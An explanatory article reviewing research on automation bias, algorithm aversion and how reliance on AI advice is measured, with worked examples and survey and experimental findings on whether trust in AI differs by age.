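# Automation bias, age and trust in AI advice under human oversight

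## What are automation bias and algorithm aversion, and how are they measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its accuracy and the other available evidence warrant. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when there is good reason to think it better than the alternative. Both matter wherever an organisation uses a decision-support system, which is software that recommends or ranks options while a person makes the formal decision. That person provides human oversight, meaning they can understand, check, override or stop the system. The organisation relies on them to catch the system's mistakes without rejecting its good advice.

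Pathologists who examine tumour tissue often have to estimate what percentage of the cells are cancerous, because some genetic tests can miss a mutation when that percentage is too low. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images on their own and then, after a two-week break, for the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working cell detector that was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on others. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one common sequencing method.

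In 67 of the 560 estimates they made with the AI's help, the experts switched from their own side of the 25% threshold to the AI's. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38. The AI still helped on average, as the typical error fell from about 14 percentage points to about 12. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, though, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary variation in hard visual estimates near the threshold.

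### Commission, omission and complacency

In their classic 1996 description of automation bias, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote that people use a machine's output as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). People take the machine's answer as a shortcut and stop looking for information themselves.

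Two kinds of error can follow. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as the pathologists did in the 38 reversals. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives a graver example from the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system that did not use AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence of errors.

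An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, such as when a pilot overlooks a gauge in the red because no alarm sounded. Omission errors are closely related to complacency, which is monitoring an automated system too little while assuming that it works. Complacency can last for years without causing an error, as long as the system does not fail. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena with attention at their center, and report that automation bias affects experts as well as novices.

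Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe outcomes in particular cases, which alone don't show that a reviewer is biased. If a system is right 94 times in 100 and the reviewer has no other information, it is sensible to follow the system every time, and the six resulting mistakes are not evidence of bias.

Algorithm aversion calls for the same caution, since someone who rejects an algorithm's good advice may simply discount all advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average. To isolate aversion to algorithms, an experimenter has to compare how people respond to the same advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a person. Horowitz and Kahn did this with matched wording. When they described the adviser as extensively tested, people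 changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an algorithm, but the reverse was true when they described it as still in training.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will perform as needed, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction. It defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and cites earlier findings that people may accept a system's advice despite reservations about the system.

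An older experiment measured that gap. In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka describes 80 students who worked through simulated flight tasks, watching gauges and a map while keeping a symbol on a moving target. Forty of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong directive six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

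Afterwards they underestimated the aid's accuracy, estimating that about 82% of its directives had been correct when the true figure was 94%. Yet on average they followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

People can rely heavily on a system they don't trust much, because a trust rating describes the system in general, while each decision depends on what else the person has to go on. Someone who thinks that a system is right six times in ten on a yes-or-no question, and that their own guess is right only half the time, does best by following the system every time, even though they would give it a poor rating. This reasoning does not justify the over-reliance of Skitka's students, who could have checked an instrument that was never wrong.

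Students' trust in the aid was somewhat related to their behaviour. Those who thought it gave more faulty directives made fewer commission errors, with a correlation of −0.44 in the report's table (the accompanying text describes the opposite relationship). This correlation leaves much of the variation in behaviour unexplained, so a survey of trust is weak evidence of how people will treat a particular recommendation.

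### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on reliance comes from one basic design. Participants answer a question alone, see advice that the experimenter has chosen to be right or wrong, and can then keep or change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They then saw a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct. Participants in a control condition received no advice.

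*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that researchers know what the person would have predicted without the AI, so that they can compare the final result with the person alone, the AI alone, and the best possible combination of the two. Without the person's first answer, researchers can't tell whether a wrong final answer that matches wrong advice shows that the advice misled the person or that the person would have made the same mistake anyway.

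*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out what can happen when the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is correct. If the person was right and the advice wrong, they can hold firm or give in. If the person was wrong and the advice right, they can accept the correction or refuse it. This yields two rates:

- **Wrong advice accepted:** the share of cases in which the person gave in, out of all those in which they were right and the advice was wrong.
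- **Correct advice rejected:** the share of cases in which the person refused the correction, out of all those in which they were wrong and the advice was right.

Many studies also report simpler figures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses an agreement fraction, which is how often participants agree with the advice, and a switch fraction, which is how often they adopt it after disagreeing at first. Neither takes into account whether the advice was correct, and nor does the main measure in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, which is how often participants switched their answers. They switched in 23% of the rounds with advice, a figure that includes rounds in which the advice matched their first answer.

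When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.51 on a version of this measure that always falls between zero and one. That average doesn't prove bias by itself, because moving about halfway is reasonable when the advice is independent and roughly as good as one's own judgement. Their better evidence of bias is that the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when it was further from the truth than their own.

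Omission errors need a different design. The standard experiment asks about every case, which directs the participant's attention to it, but an omission error happens because the aid gives no advice and nothing else draws attention to the case. The design also needs a comparison group, because people miss things even when no machine is helping them. Skitka therefore gave the same events to students who had no aid. On the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others.

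### One hundred recommendations

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI system that is right in 80. Working alone, each reviewer is right in 60 of the 80 cases that the AI gets right and 15 of the 20 that it gets wrong, for a total of 75. Each therefore disagrees with the AI at first in 35 cases. Neither changes an answer that matches the AI's.

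| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the AI's | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Switched after disagreeing | 15 of 35 | 15 of 35 |
| Final answer correct | 84 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Wrong advice accepted, all cases | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Wrong advice accepted, disagreements only | 3 of 15 (20%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Correct advice rejected, all cases | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
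| Correct advice rejected, disagreements only | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Ana and Ben follow the AI equally often and switch equally often. They differ in calibration, which is how well a person's trust or reliance matches the system's accuracy. Ana switches mostly when the AI is right, and ends up more accurate than she or the AI would be alone. Ben follows 80% of the AI's recommendations whether they are right or wrong, so his agreement is no evidence that the AI is correct. He would be more accurate if he ignored the AI, and more accurate still if he always followed it.

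The table also shows that including cases in which the reviewer already agreed with the advice can change which weakness looks bigger. Across all cases, Ana accepts 40% of wrong advice and rejects 10% of correct advice, so over-reliance looks like her main weakness. When only disagreements are counted, she accepts 20% of wrong advice and rejects 40% of correct advice, so under-reliance looks like the bigger one. Her behaviour is the same in both counts, but the rates differ because five of the eight wrong recommendations she accepted matched mistakes she had already made, and most of the correct advice she "accepted" only repeated her own answer.

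The right count depends on the question. Researchers who want to learn whether advice changes people's minds need the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. A hospital that wants to know how many of the AI's errors will get past its staff needs all the cases, because a patient is no better off if the doctor and the AI made the same mistake independently.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 reversals by all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right, and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. By that measure Ben would score only 11%, although he accepts four out of five wrong recommendations. That is the top of the 6% to 11% range they cite from other medical studies. A person can therefore have a low rate by this measure and still catch very few of the AI's errors.

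Measurement schemes differ in their labels as well as their denominators. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measurement methods, compares three schemes in current use. When a person switches from a wrong answer to follow correct advice, the change counts as appropriate reliance in one scheme, correct AI reliance in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. Under the definitions above, it is not over-reliance, because the advice was correct.

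Outside the laboratory, reviewers often see the recommendation before they form a view, and perhaps nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. An organisation can address the second problem by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and checking whether reviewers catch them. This measures how much wrong advice gets through. To find out whether the advice caused a reviewer's mistake, the organisation still needs the answer the reviewer gave before seeing the advice, or a comparison group that works without the system.

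### Age, cohort and period

Comparisons between older and younger reviewers also have to separate age, cohort and period effects. An age effect is a difference due to growing older, and a cohort effect is a difference due to when people were born. A period effect is a difference due to when the measurement was made, such as a change in everyone's attitudes after a new kind of AI becomes common.

People of different ages may also differ in AI background, which combines their knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn measure it with an index that weights familiarity and experience at 40% each and scores on a short quiz at 20%. A 70-year-old and a 30-year-old who answer the same survey in 2026 differ in age and year of birth, and quite possibly in AI background and skill at the task. A gap between their answers is therefore not enough to tell which of these differences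 caused it.

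## Why do people accept wrong advice and reject good advice?

A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked and trusted the machine anyway. Researchers began by studying the first possibility in aircraft cockpits.

### Advice in place of a search

In 1992, Mosier and colleagues tested pilots in a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of the pilots who used it did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. This suggests that a quarter of the pilots would have shut down the wrong engine even without the automated advice.

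The best-known early demonstration of automation bias is a flight experiment with 80 students that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. The students could have avoided each error they made with the automated aid by looking once at the gauges.

Skitka and her colleagues attribute this to people's habit of saving mental effort. On this account, people can follow a computer's advice without believing it is cleverer than they are. In later work, the same researchers found that people who believed computers were superior made more commission errors, but the relationship was fairly weak, whereas an earlier experiment had found a strong one. Jovchevski and colleagues report the researchers' explanation that all the relevant information in the earlier experiment was easy to get. When checking takes almost no effort, people's beliefs about the machine largely determine whether they follow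 it. As information becomes harder to get, their vigilance and willingness to make an effort matter more.

Lyell and colleagues (2017, also described by Jovchevski and colleagues) found similar behavior in 120 final-year medical students who wrote prescriptions in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3%, compared with working without advice. The researchers partly attributed this to students looking up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

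### Attention moved elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review offered an explanation based on attention. A person doing several jobs at once has to take attention away from something, and it is reasonable to take it from a machine that usually works. In the flight experiment, every glance at the gauges took the students' attention from the tracking task, and the aid seemed to make the glances unnecessary. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the review as finding that people skip independent checks most when their mental workload is high.

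The review also listed conditions that make automation bias more likely. The bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis, and stronger when users aren't told how confident the aid is in each case. Workload, time constraints and the way an organisation divides accountability also affect it.

Competing tasks can't fully explain automation bias, because Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review of the medical evidence also found it in people who had only one task, such as interpreting a heart trace or looking for cancer on a scan. Attention can also fail while a person is looking straight at the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey noted little evidence on whether people who make commission errors give contrary information too little weight or fail to take it in at all. If limited attention is the cause, people with less working memory to spare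 should be more vulnerable, which is one reason to expect differences with age.

### The effort of checking and of disagreeing

Advice saves work only if checking it takes less effort than doing the task from scratch. Consistent with this, earlier studies cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that showing people an explanation for an AI's answer can increase over-reliance, but reduces it when the explanation makes the answer easier to check than to work out alone.

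Disagreeing can also take more effort than agreeing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop*, a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures. They used the first three tables to shape the workers' impression of the AI and scored the other seven, four of which had wrong figures.

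Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. This extra work led them to reject fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, so they missed more of the AI's errors but made fewer unnecessary changes. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers took the workers' characteristics into account. Whether this greater tendency to agree matters depends on which mistake does more harm. In a hospital or a targeting cell, missing an error may be far worse than querying a correct figure.

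Half of the workers could win a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate tenth, but this made no clear difference to their performance. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that workers were already doing their best at a hard task.

The results for different kinds of error support the second explanation. Workers caught about 82% of the figures with a typo, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules for reporting emissions. They spent almost the same time on wrong figures (54 seconds on average) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so there is no sign that the wrong ones made them look harder. Workers may have missed many of the errors because they lacked knowledge rather than because they made too little effort. The experiment had no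 group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the AI caused.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied people who could choose whether to ask for advice. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Their three experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants in total.

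The participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. The best-known question of this type asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, but the right answer is five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o beside the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time.

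People opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was correct and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

Some of the people counted in the second figure as having "followed" the chatbot would have given the same wrong answer without it. Shaw and Nave did not record people's first answers, so we cannot tell how many. But people working alone answered 54% of the questions incorrectly, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give. Accuracy is better evidence of the chatbot's influence. It was 45.8% for people working alone, 71.0% when the available chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all questions, including those where people never opened it. If it had no effect on those, it lowered accuracy by about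 27 points where people did consult it. That effect is still large, but much smaller than a reader might infer from "four out of five".

Participants who reported more trust in AI followed its wrong answers more often, but they rated their trust after the task, so their experience with the chatbot may have shaped the rating. When the researchers pooled the experiments, participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were better at resisting wrong answers.

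In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, this group rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Evidently, many people could find the errors but had not been trying to. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The feedback may explain most of the improvement, since a bonus alone had no effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment. But the results may also differ because reasoning puzzles are easier to check than emissions tables.

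People in both experiments had little reason to care about the result beyond a small payment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, the participants were experts doing tasks from their own field. Experts at their own work have both more knowledge and more at stake, so the count doesn't show which of the two protects them. The protection is also incomplete, since the pathologists who abandoned correct estimates were experts too.

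### Does time pressure make it worse?

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 228 participants had 30 seconds to answer each question and 257 had no time limit. The limit did not increase how often participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). They followed correct answers less often under the limit (67.4% against 80.3%), but there was no reliable statistical evidence that the limit affected responses to correct and wrong advice differently.

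The time limit clearly lowered people's accuracy. It fell from 46.9% to 32.6% when they answered without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% when they answered with it. Late answers counted as wrong.

Gupta (2026) writes in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece about military AI, that the time limit "roughly tripled the odds" of surrendering to a faulty AI rather than overriding it. The figure comes from Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of their experiments, which gave an odds ratio of 3.19. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 9.88, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a nearly tenfold increase in the odds. The ratio also compares people who followed the chatbot's wrong answer only with those who rejected it and then got the question right. Under the time limit, the share who rejected it and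 got the question right fell by about 12 percentage points to 6.2%, while the share who rejected it but still got the question wrong rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. Much of the change in the odds therefore comes from people who resisted the AI but couldn't find the right answer in time.

Other experiments suggest that time pressure affects how far people move towards advice more than how often they give in to it. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists under time pressure did not abandon correct judgements for wrong AI estimates more often, but they made larger errors when they did. Beck and colleagues cite work by Rastogi and others (2022) in which people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time. Losing the ability to correct the AI is a serious problem for an organisation that relies on human review, even if time pressure makes reviewers no more willing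 to follow its advice.

### Low confidence in oneself

People who doubt their own judgement have good reason to rely on advice. Whether they rely on it too much depends on how their judgement compares with the system's, and they may overestimate the system from the start. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) asked participants to predict how well an automated aid and a human assistant would do at the same task, and most expected the aid to do much better.

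Asking for advice makes people more confident. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 65.3% among people working alone and 77.0% among those with the chatbot, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not reliably fall among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. A reviewer's confidence after seeing the advice is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone has checked it.

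### Why a better system's errors are harder to catch

Low self-confidence becomes more reasonable as systems improve. When the invented reviewers Ana and Ben disagreed with their AI, it was right in 20 of 35 cases, or 57%. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 98%, while the reviewers' accuracy stays the same and their errors are independent of the AI's. In 1,000 cases, only the AI would be right in 245 and only the reviewer in 15, so the AI would be right in 94% of disagreements. A reviewer with no other information would do best to accept the AI's answer every time, but would then catch none of its errors.

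The reviewer could instead look for more evidence, but this also becomes less rewarding as the system improves. If a check takes one minute and always works, a reviewer finds an error every five minutes on average when the system is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, but only every hour and 40 minutes when it is wrong in one case out of 100. During long stretches without finding an error, reviewers also get no practice at recognising one.

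The errors that remain after an AI improves may also be harder to spot. In the emissions experiment, workers caught 82% of swapped digits but 31% of conceptual errors. If a developer eliminated swapped digits, conceptual errors would make up a larger share of what remained, and reviewers' catch rate would fall even if they worked just as hard.

A better system can still be safer overall, because fewer errors are there to catch. The number that get through is

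$$\text{errors that get through} = \text{errors made} \times (1 - \text{share caught})$$

Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 80% of them, so 20 get through. If the system improves to 50 errors but reviewers relax and catch only half, 25 get through, which is more than before. If it improves further to 10 errors, at most 10 get through, even if reviewers catch none. The danger is greatest at intermediate accuracy, when people stop checking a system that still makes too many errors to go unchecked.

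Some experiments suggest that people rely more on a system after seeing it perform well. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Saragih and Morrison in which people accepted algorithmic advice more readily after the algorithm had performed well. In another 2021 study they cite, by Nourani and others, people relied more on a system and made more errors if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. In Beck and colleagues' own experiment, whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no difference to how workers treated the next seven. But three cases are a very short run, and nobody told the workers whether the figures were right, so the result has little bearing on an operator who has watched a system work for months.

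### Weak and strong automation bias

These causes can all lead to the same wrong decision, but they differ in what the person knew at the time. Jovchevski and colleagues use this difference to divide automation bias into two types. Weak automation bias means following a system, or its silence, without checking available evidence that contradicts it. Strong automation bias means following the system even after attending to that evidence.

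Both types require that the person could realistically have consulted the evidence and, with the expertise their role demands, recognised the contradiction. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count an error as automation bias if the workload or the design of the system made checking unreasonably difficult. If an operator with ten seconds per case and no way to check approves a wrong recommendation, the fault lies with whoever set up the work that way.

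The medical students who looked up too little information before prescribing are an example of weak bias. Strong bias is harder to demonstrate. Jovchevski and colleagues offer the pathologists' 38 reversals as a close example. But the pathologists had made their independent estimates at least two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. Some may also have glanced at the AI's number without properly examining the image again, which would be weak bias.

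A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues gives better evidence, because participants formed their own view shortly before the advice arrived. In a game, they chose whether to cooperate with another player, whose past behaviour they could see. Among those who thought the other player was very likely to refuse to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

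Jovchevski and colleagues argue that over-trust means trusting a system more than its abilities warrant, however confident the person feels. This is their answer to the objection that these people may have deferred rationally because they lacked confidence in their own view. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with this kind of income, but accepts the label anyway because the system has usually been right.

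The officer is biased because they followed the system despite knowing of a specific flaw that was a reason to discount it in this case. An equally unsure officer who knew of no such flaw might be sensible to follow a system with a good record, even if it turned out to be wrong. Strong bias therefore exists, but switching from a right answer to a wrong one doesn't prove it. The two types also call for different responses, since a person who has already seen the contrary evidence gains little from being reminded to look at it.

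Some people follow a system they don't trust because doing so protects them, not because their judgement of it is biased. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because they reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. Doctors in the United States face similar pressure from NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, because prescribing against its recommendations may get them flagged as overprescribers.

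### Why people reject good advice

Under-reliance often begins when people see a model make a mistake. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), participants chose whether to base forecasts on a statistical model or on human judgement. Those who had watched the model perform and make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. Participants forgave a human forecaster more easily for similar mistakes.

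Logg, Minson and Moore seemed to find the opposite in 2019. Their participants gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Shaw and Nave cite the two papers as evidence that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it err, but often prefer algorithms to human judgement in structured tasks.

The two results are compatible because they concern different moments. Logg and her colleagues measured how people treat an algorithm before they know how well it performs, while Dietvorst and his colleagues measured how people treat it after watching it fail. High expectations may even cause the later disappointment. People expect other people to make mistakes, so a mistake changes their opinion of a person much less than their opinion of a machine they thought was nearly perfect. What people hear about an adviser in advance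 also matters, as it did when Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as tested or as still in training.

Later work shows that people's response to visible errors is more complicated. An error can lower someone's confidence only if they notice it. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment received plenty of wrong answers, but nobody pointed them out, and participants showed little sign of becoming wary. In the third experiment, participants learned after each question whether their own answer had been right. Seeing errors made them more selective. They rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers, as described above, but when they consulted it they followed 92.2% of its correct answers, compared with 87.6% in the control group.

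The type of task probably explains much of this difference. Someone who doubts an answer to a reasoning puzzle can work through the puzzle again and judge that answer on its own. Nobody can check a forecast before the event, so people have to decide whether to trust the forecaster in general, and one memorable failure can be enough to lose their trust. If so, aversion should be most common where people can't verify individual recommendations, though neither team compared the two kinds of task.

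Explaining the error can also restore trust, sometimes too much. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people trusted an automated aid more after learning why it might make mistakes, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

False alarms are another common cause of under-reliance, and they can make an accurate detector look useless. For example, a detector for a fault that occurs in one case in 1,000 might catch 99% of real faults and wrongly flag 1% of normal cases. In 100,000 cases it would raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about nine alarms in ten would be false. An operator who learned to ignore the alarms would be right most of the time but would miss nearly every real fault.

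Some people distrust AI before they have seen it make an error. Of the workers in the emissions experiment, 1,230 had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more negative views caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues conclude that scepticism helps people review AI output. However, four of the seven scored figures in their experiment were wrong, so rejecting every figure would have scored 57% and accepting every figure 43%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, rejecting every figure would score 5%.

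## Do younger people say they trust AI more than older people do?

Younger people use AI far more than older people do, but they don't consistently say they trust it more. Some surveys and experiments find more trust among the young, some find more among the old, and some find no clear difference. Part of the confusion comes from treating several attitudes as one. A person can use a chatbot every day and think most of its answers are accurate, yet expect AI to harm society and still look up anything important elsewhere.

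### Use, optimism and trust in surveys

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The table shows some of the results by age. The last row is calculated from Pew's percentages.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Very or extremely confident using them | 31% | 23% | 12% | 6% |
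| Expect AI to affect society negatively | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Expect AI to affect society positively | 14% | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Ask chatbots for medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Ask for medical advice, as a share of chatbot users | 41% | 41% | 40% | 48% |

Adults under 30 were nearly three times as likely as those 65 and over to use chatbots, and they were also the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. The oldest group was less pessimistic mainly because more of them were unsure what effect AI would have (21%, compared with 8% of those under 30). The shares expecting a positive effect were almost the same.

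The large gap in confidence partly reflects who uses chatbots. Most people over 65 don't, so they could hardly say they were confident using them. Among those who do, about 26% are highly confident, compared with 47% of the youngest users. The question also concerns people's skill with a chatbot rather than their trust in it, and someone can be skilled because they know when not to believe it.

Asking AI for medical advice comes closer to relying on it. The age gap in asking disappears once non-users are left out, and the oldest users may be slightly more likely to ask. Pew's figures don't show whether people followed the advice.

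These comparisons can also become outdated quickly. In 2024, 55% of adults under 30 and 12% of those over 65 told Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot, although the question was worded slightly differently. An earlier poll on AI in general found the same lead among young people. In AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025), 60% of adults had used AI to search for information, and the figure was 74% among those under 30, according to Florida Politics' *How U.S. adults are using AI, according to AP-NORC polling*.

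In November 2025, the polling organisation NORC asked 1,090 US adults how much they trusted information provided by AI, which none of these questions measures. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share with "some" or "a lot" of trust was 55% at ages 18 to 29, 42% at 30 to 44, 55% at 45 to 59 and 50% at 60 and over. If the four groups were the same size, each percentage would have a margin of error of at least six points. The difference between the youngest and oldest groups could therefore easily be due to chance, though the lower figure for ages 30 to 44 is less likely to be.

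NORC suggests that people in their thirties and early forties understand AI's limitations and remember earlier technology bubbles, but the poll didn't test this explanation.

Trust varied much more with how often people used AI than with their age. Of those who used it daily in their personal lives, 80% had at least some trust in its information, compared with 20% of those who never used it. The survey can't show whether using AI increases trust or people who already trust AI use it more.

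Given this strong link between use and trust, the difference in trust between young and old is surprisingly small. NORC's figures imply that about 68% of all personal users had at least some trust. AI was used by 73% of the youngest group and 50% of the oldest. If trust among users were the same at every age, and trust among non-users were too, this difference in use alone would put the youngest group about 11 points ahead on trust, but it was only 5 points ahead. The shortfall could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that young users are especially trusting.

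### Four generations rate the same answers

People answering a survey about "AI" may have different things in mind, such as a homework helper, a search summary or a self-driving car. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* by showing people of different ages the same answers from the same simulated system.

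The 1,485 participants were US adults from four generations, with 352 to 380 in each. Each person went through 20 pre-typed questions about health disorders, medication, careers, travel and cooking, clicking a button to "ask" each one. One question was whether it was safe to take the drug Topamax with Tylenol. The system appeared to process the question for a moment, then displayed an answer that the researchers had written in advance and believed to be accurate. Half of the participants also heard a synthetic voice read the answer aloud. The answer began "Here's what I found" for half of the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the others.

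After each answer, participants rated how accurate and how risky it was and said whether they would check it with another source. At the end, they rated the system's overall trustworthiness on a five-point scale. The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means a generation tended to give higher ratings than the average of the four generations, and a ratio below 1 means it tended to give lower ratings.

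| | Gen Z (18–26) | Millennials (27–42) | Gen X (43–57) | Baby Boomers (58–77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is trustworthy | 0.64 | No clear difference | 1.24 | No clear difference |
| The answers are accurate | 0.76 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

Odds ratios compare odds rather than probabilities, so a ratio of 0.64 doesn't mean that Gen Z was 64% as likely to trust the system. If half of an average group rated the system as trustworthy, a ratio of 0.64 would correspond to about 39% of Gen Z, and 1.24 to about 55% of Gen X. These differences are moderate, and both generations include many people who trust the system and many who are sceptical.

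Trust did not simply rise with age either. Baby Boomers, like Gen Z, rated the answers as less accurate than average. But they also rated the system as more human-like than average, so seeing it as human-like evidently didn't make them believe it. A third measure combined ratings of whether the system was honest, unbiased, knowledgeable and acting in the user's interest. On this measure, trust increased steadily with age, but the four ratings were only weakly related to one another, which makes the total hard to interpret. Baby Boomers look more trusting than other people, about as trusting, or less trusting, depending on the measure.

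Hearing the voice made people rate identically worded answers as slightly more accurate, and the effect was about the same in all four generations.

Cohn and colleagues suggest that Gen Z may be warier because young people have seen more of AI's mistakes. They did not measure participants' experience with language models, so this is a guess. The experiment also cannot show whether wariness makes Gen Z better judges of AI, because every answer was accurate.

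A statistical model based on generations fitted the accuracy ratings better than one based on age in years. However, the age model could only fit a straight line, whereas the ratings rose from Gen Z to Millennials and then fell, so the better fit does not show that people's year of birth matters more than their age.

After accounting for how accurate and risky participants thought each answer was, Cohn and colleagues found that age made no overall difference to whether people said they would check it. But older people were more likely than younger people to say they would check answers about medication and health, and less likely to say so for cooking, travel and careers. The effect was largest for medication, where the odds of a stronger intention to check rose by 40% for each standard deviation increase in age, and for cooking, where they fell by 24%.

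This is probably because people have different things at stake. Older people take more medicines, so a mistake about drug interactions could harm them more, while a 22-year-old may care more about a mistake in career advice. Older people would look careless in a survey only about recipes but cautious in one only about medicines.

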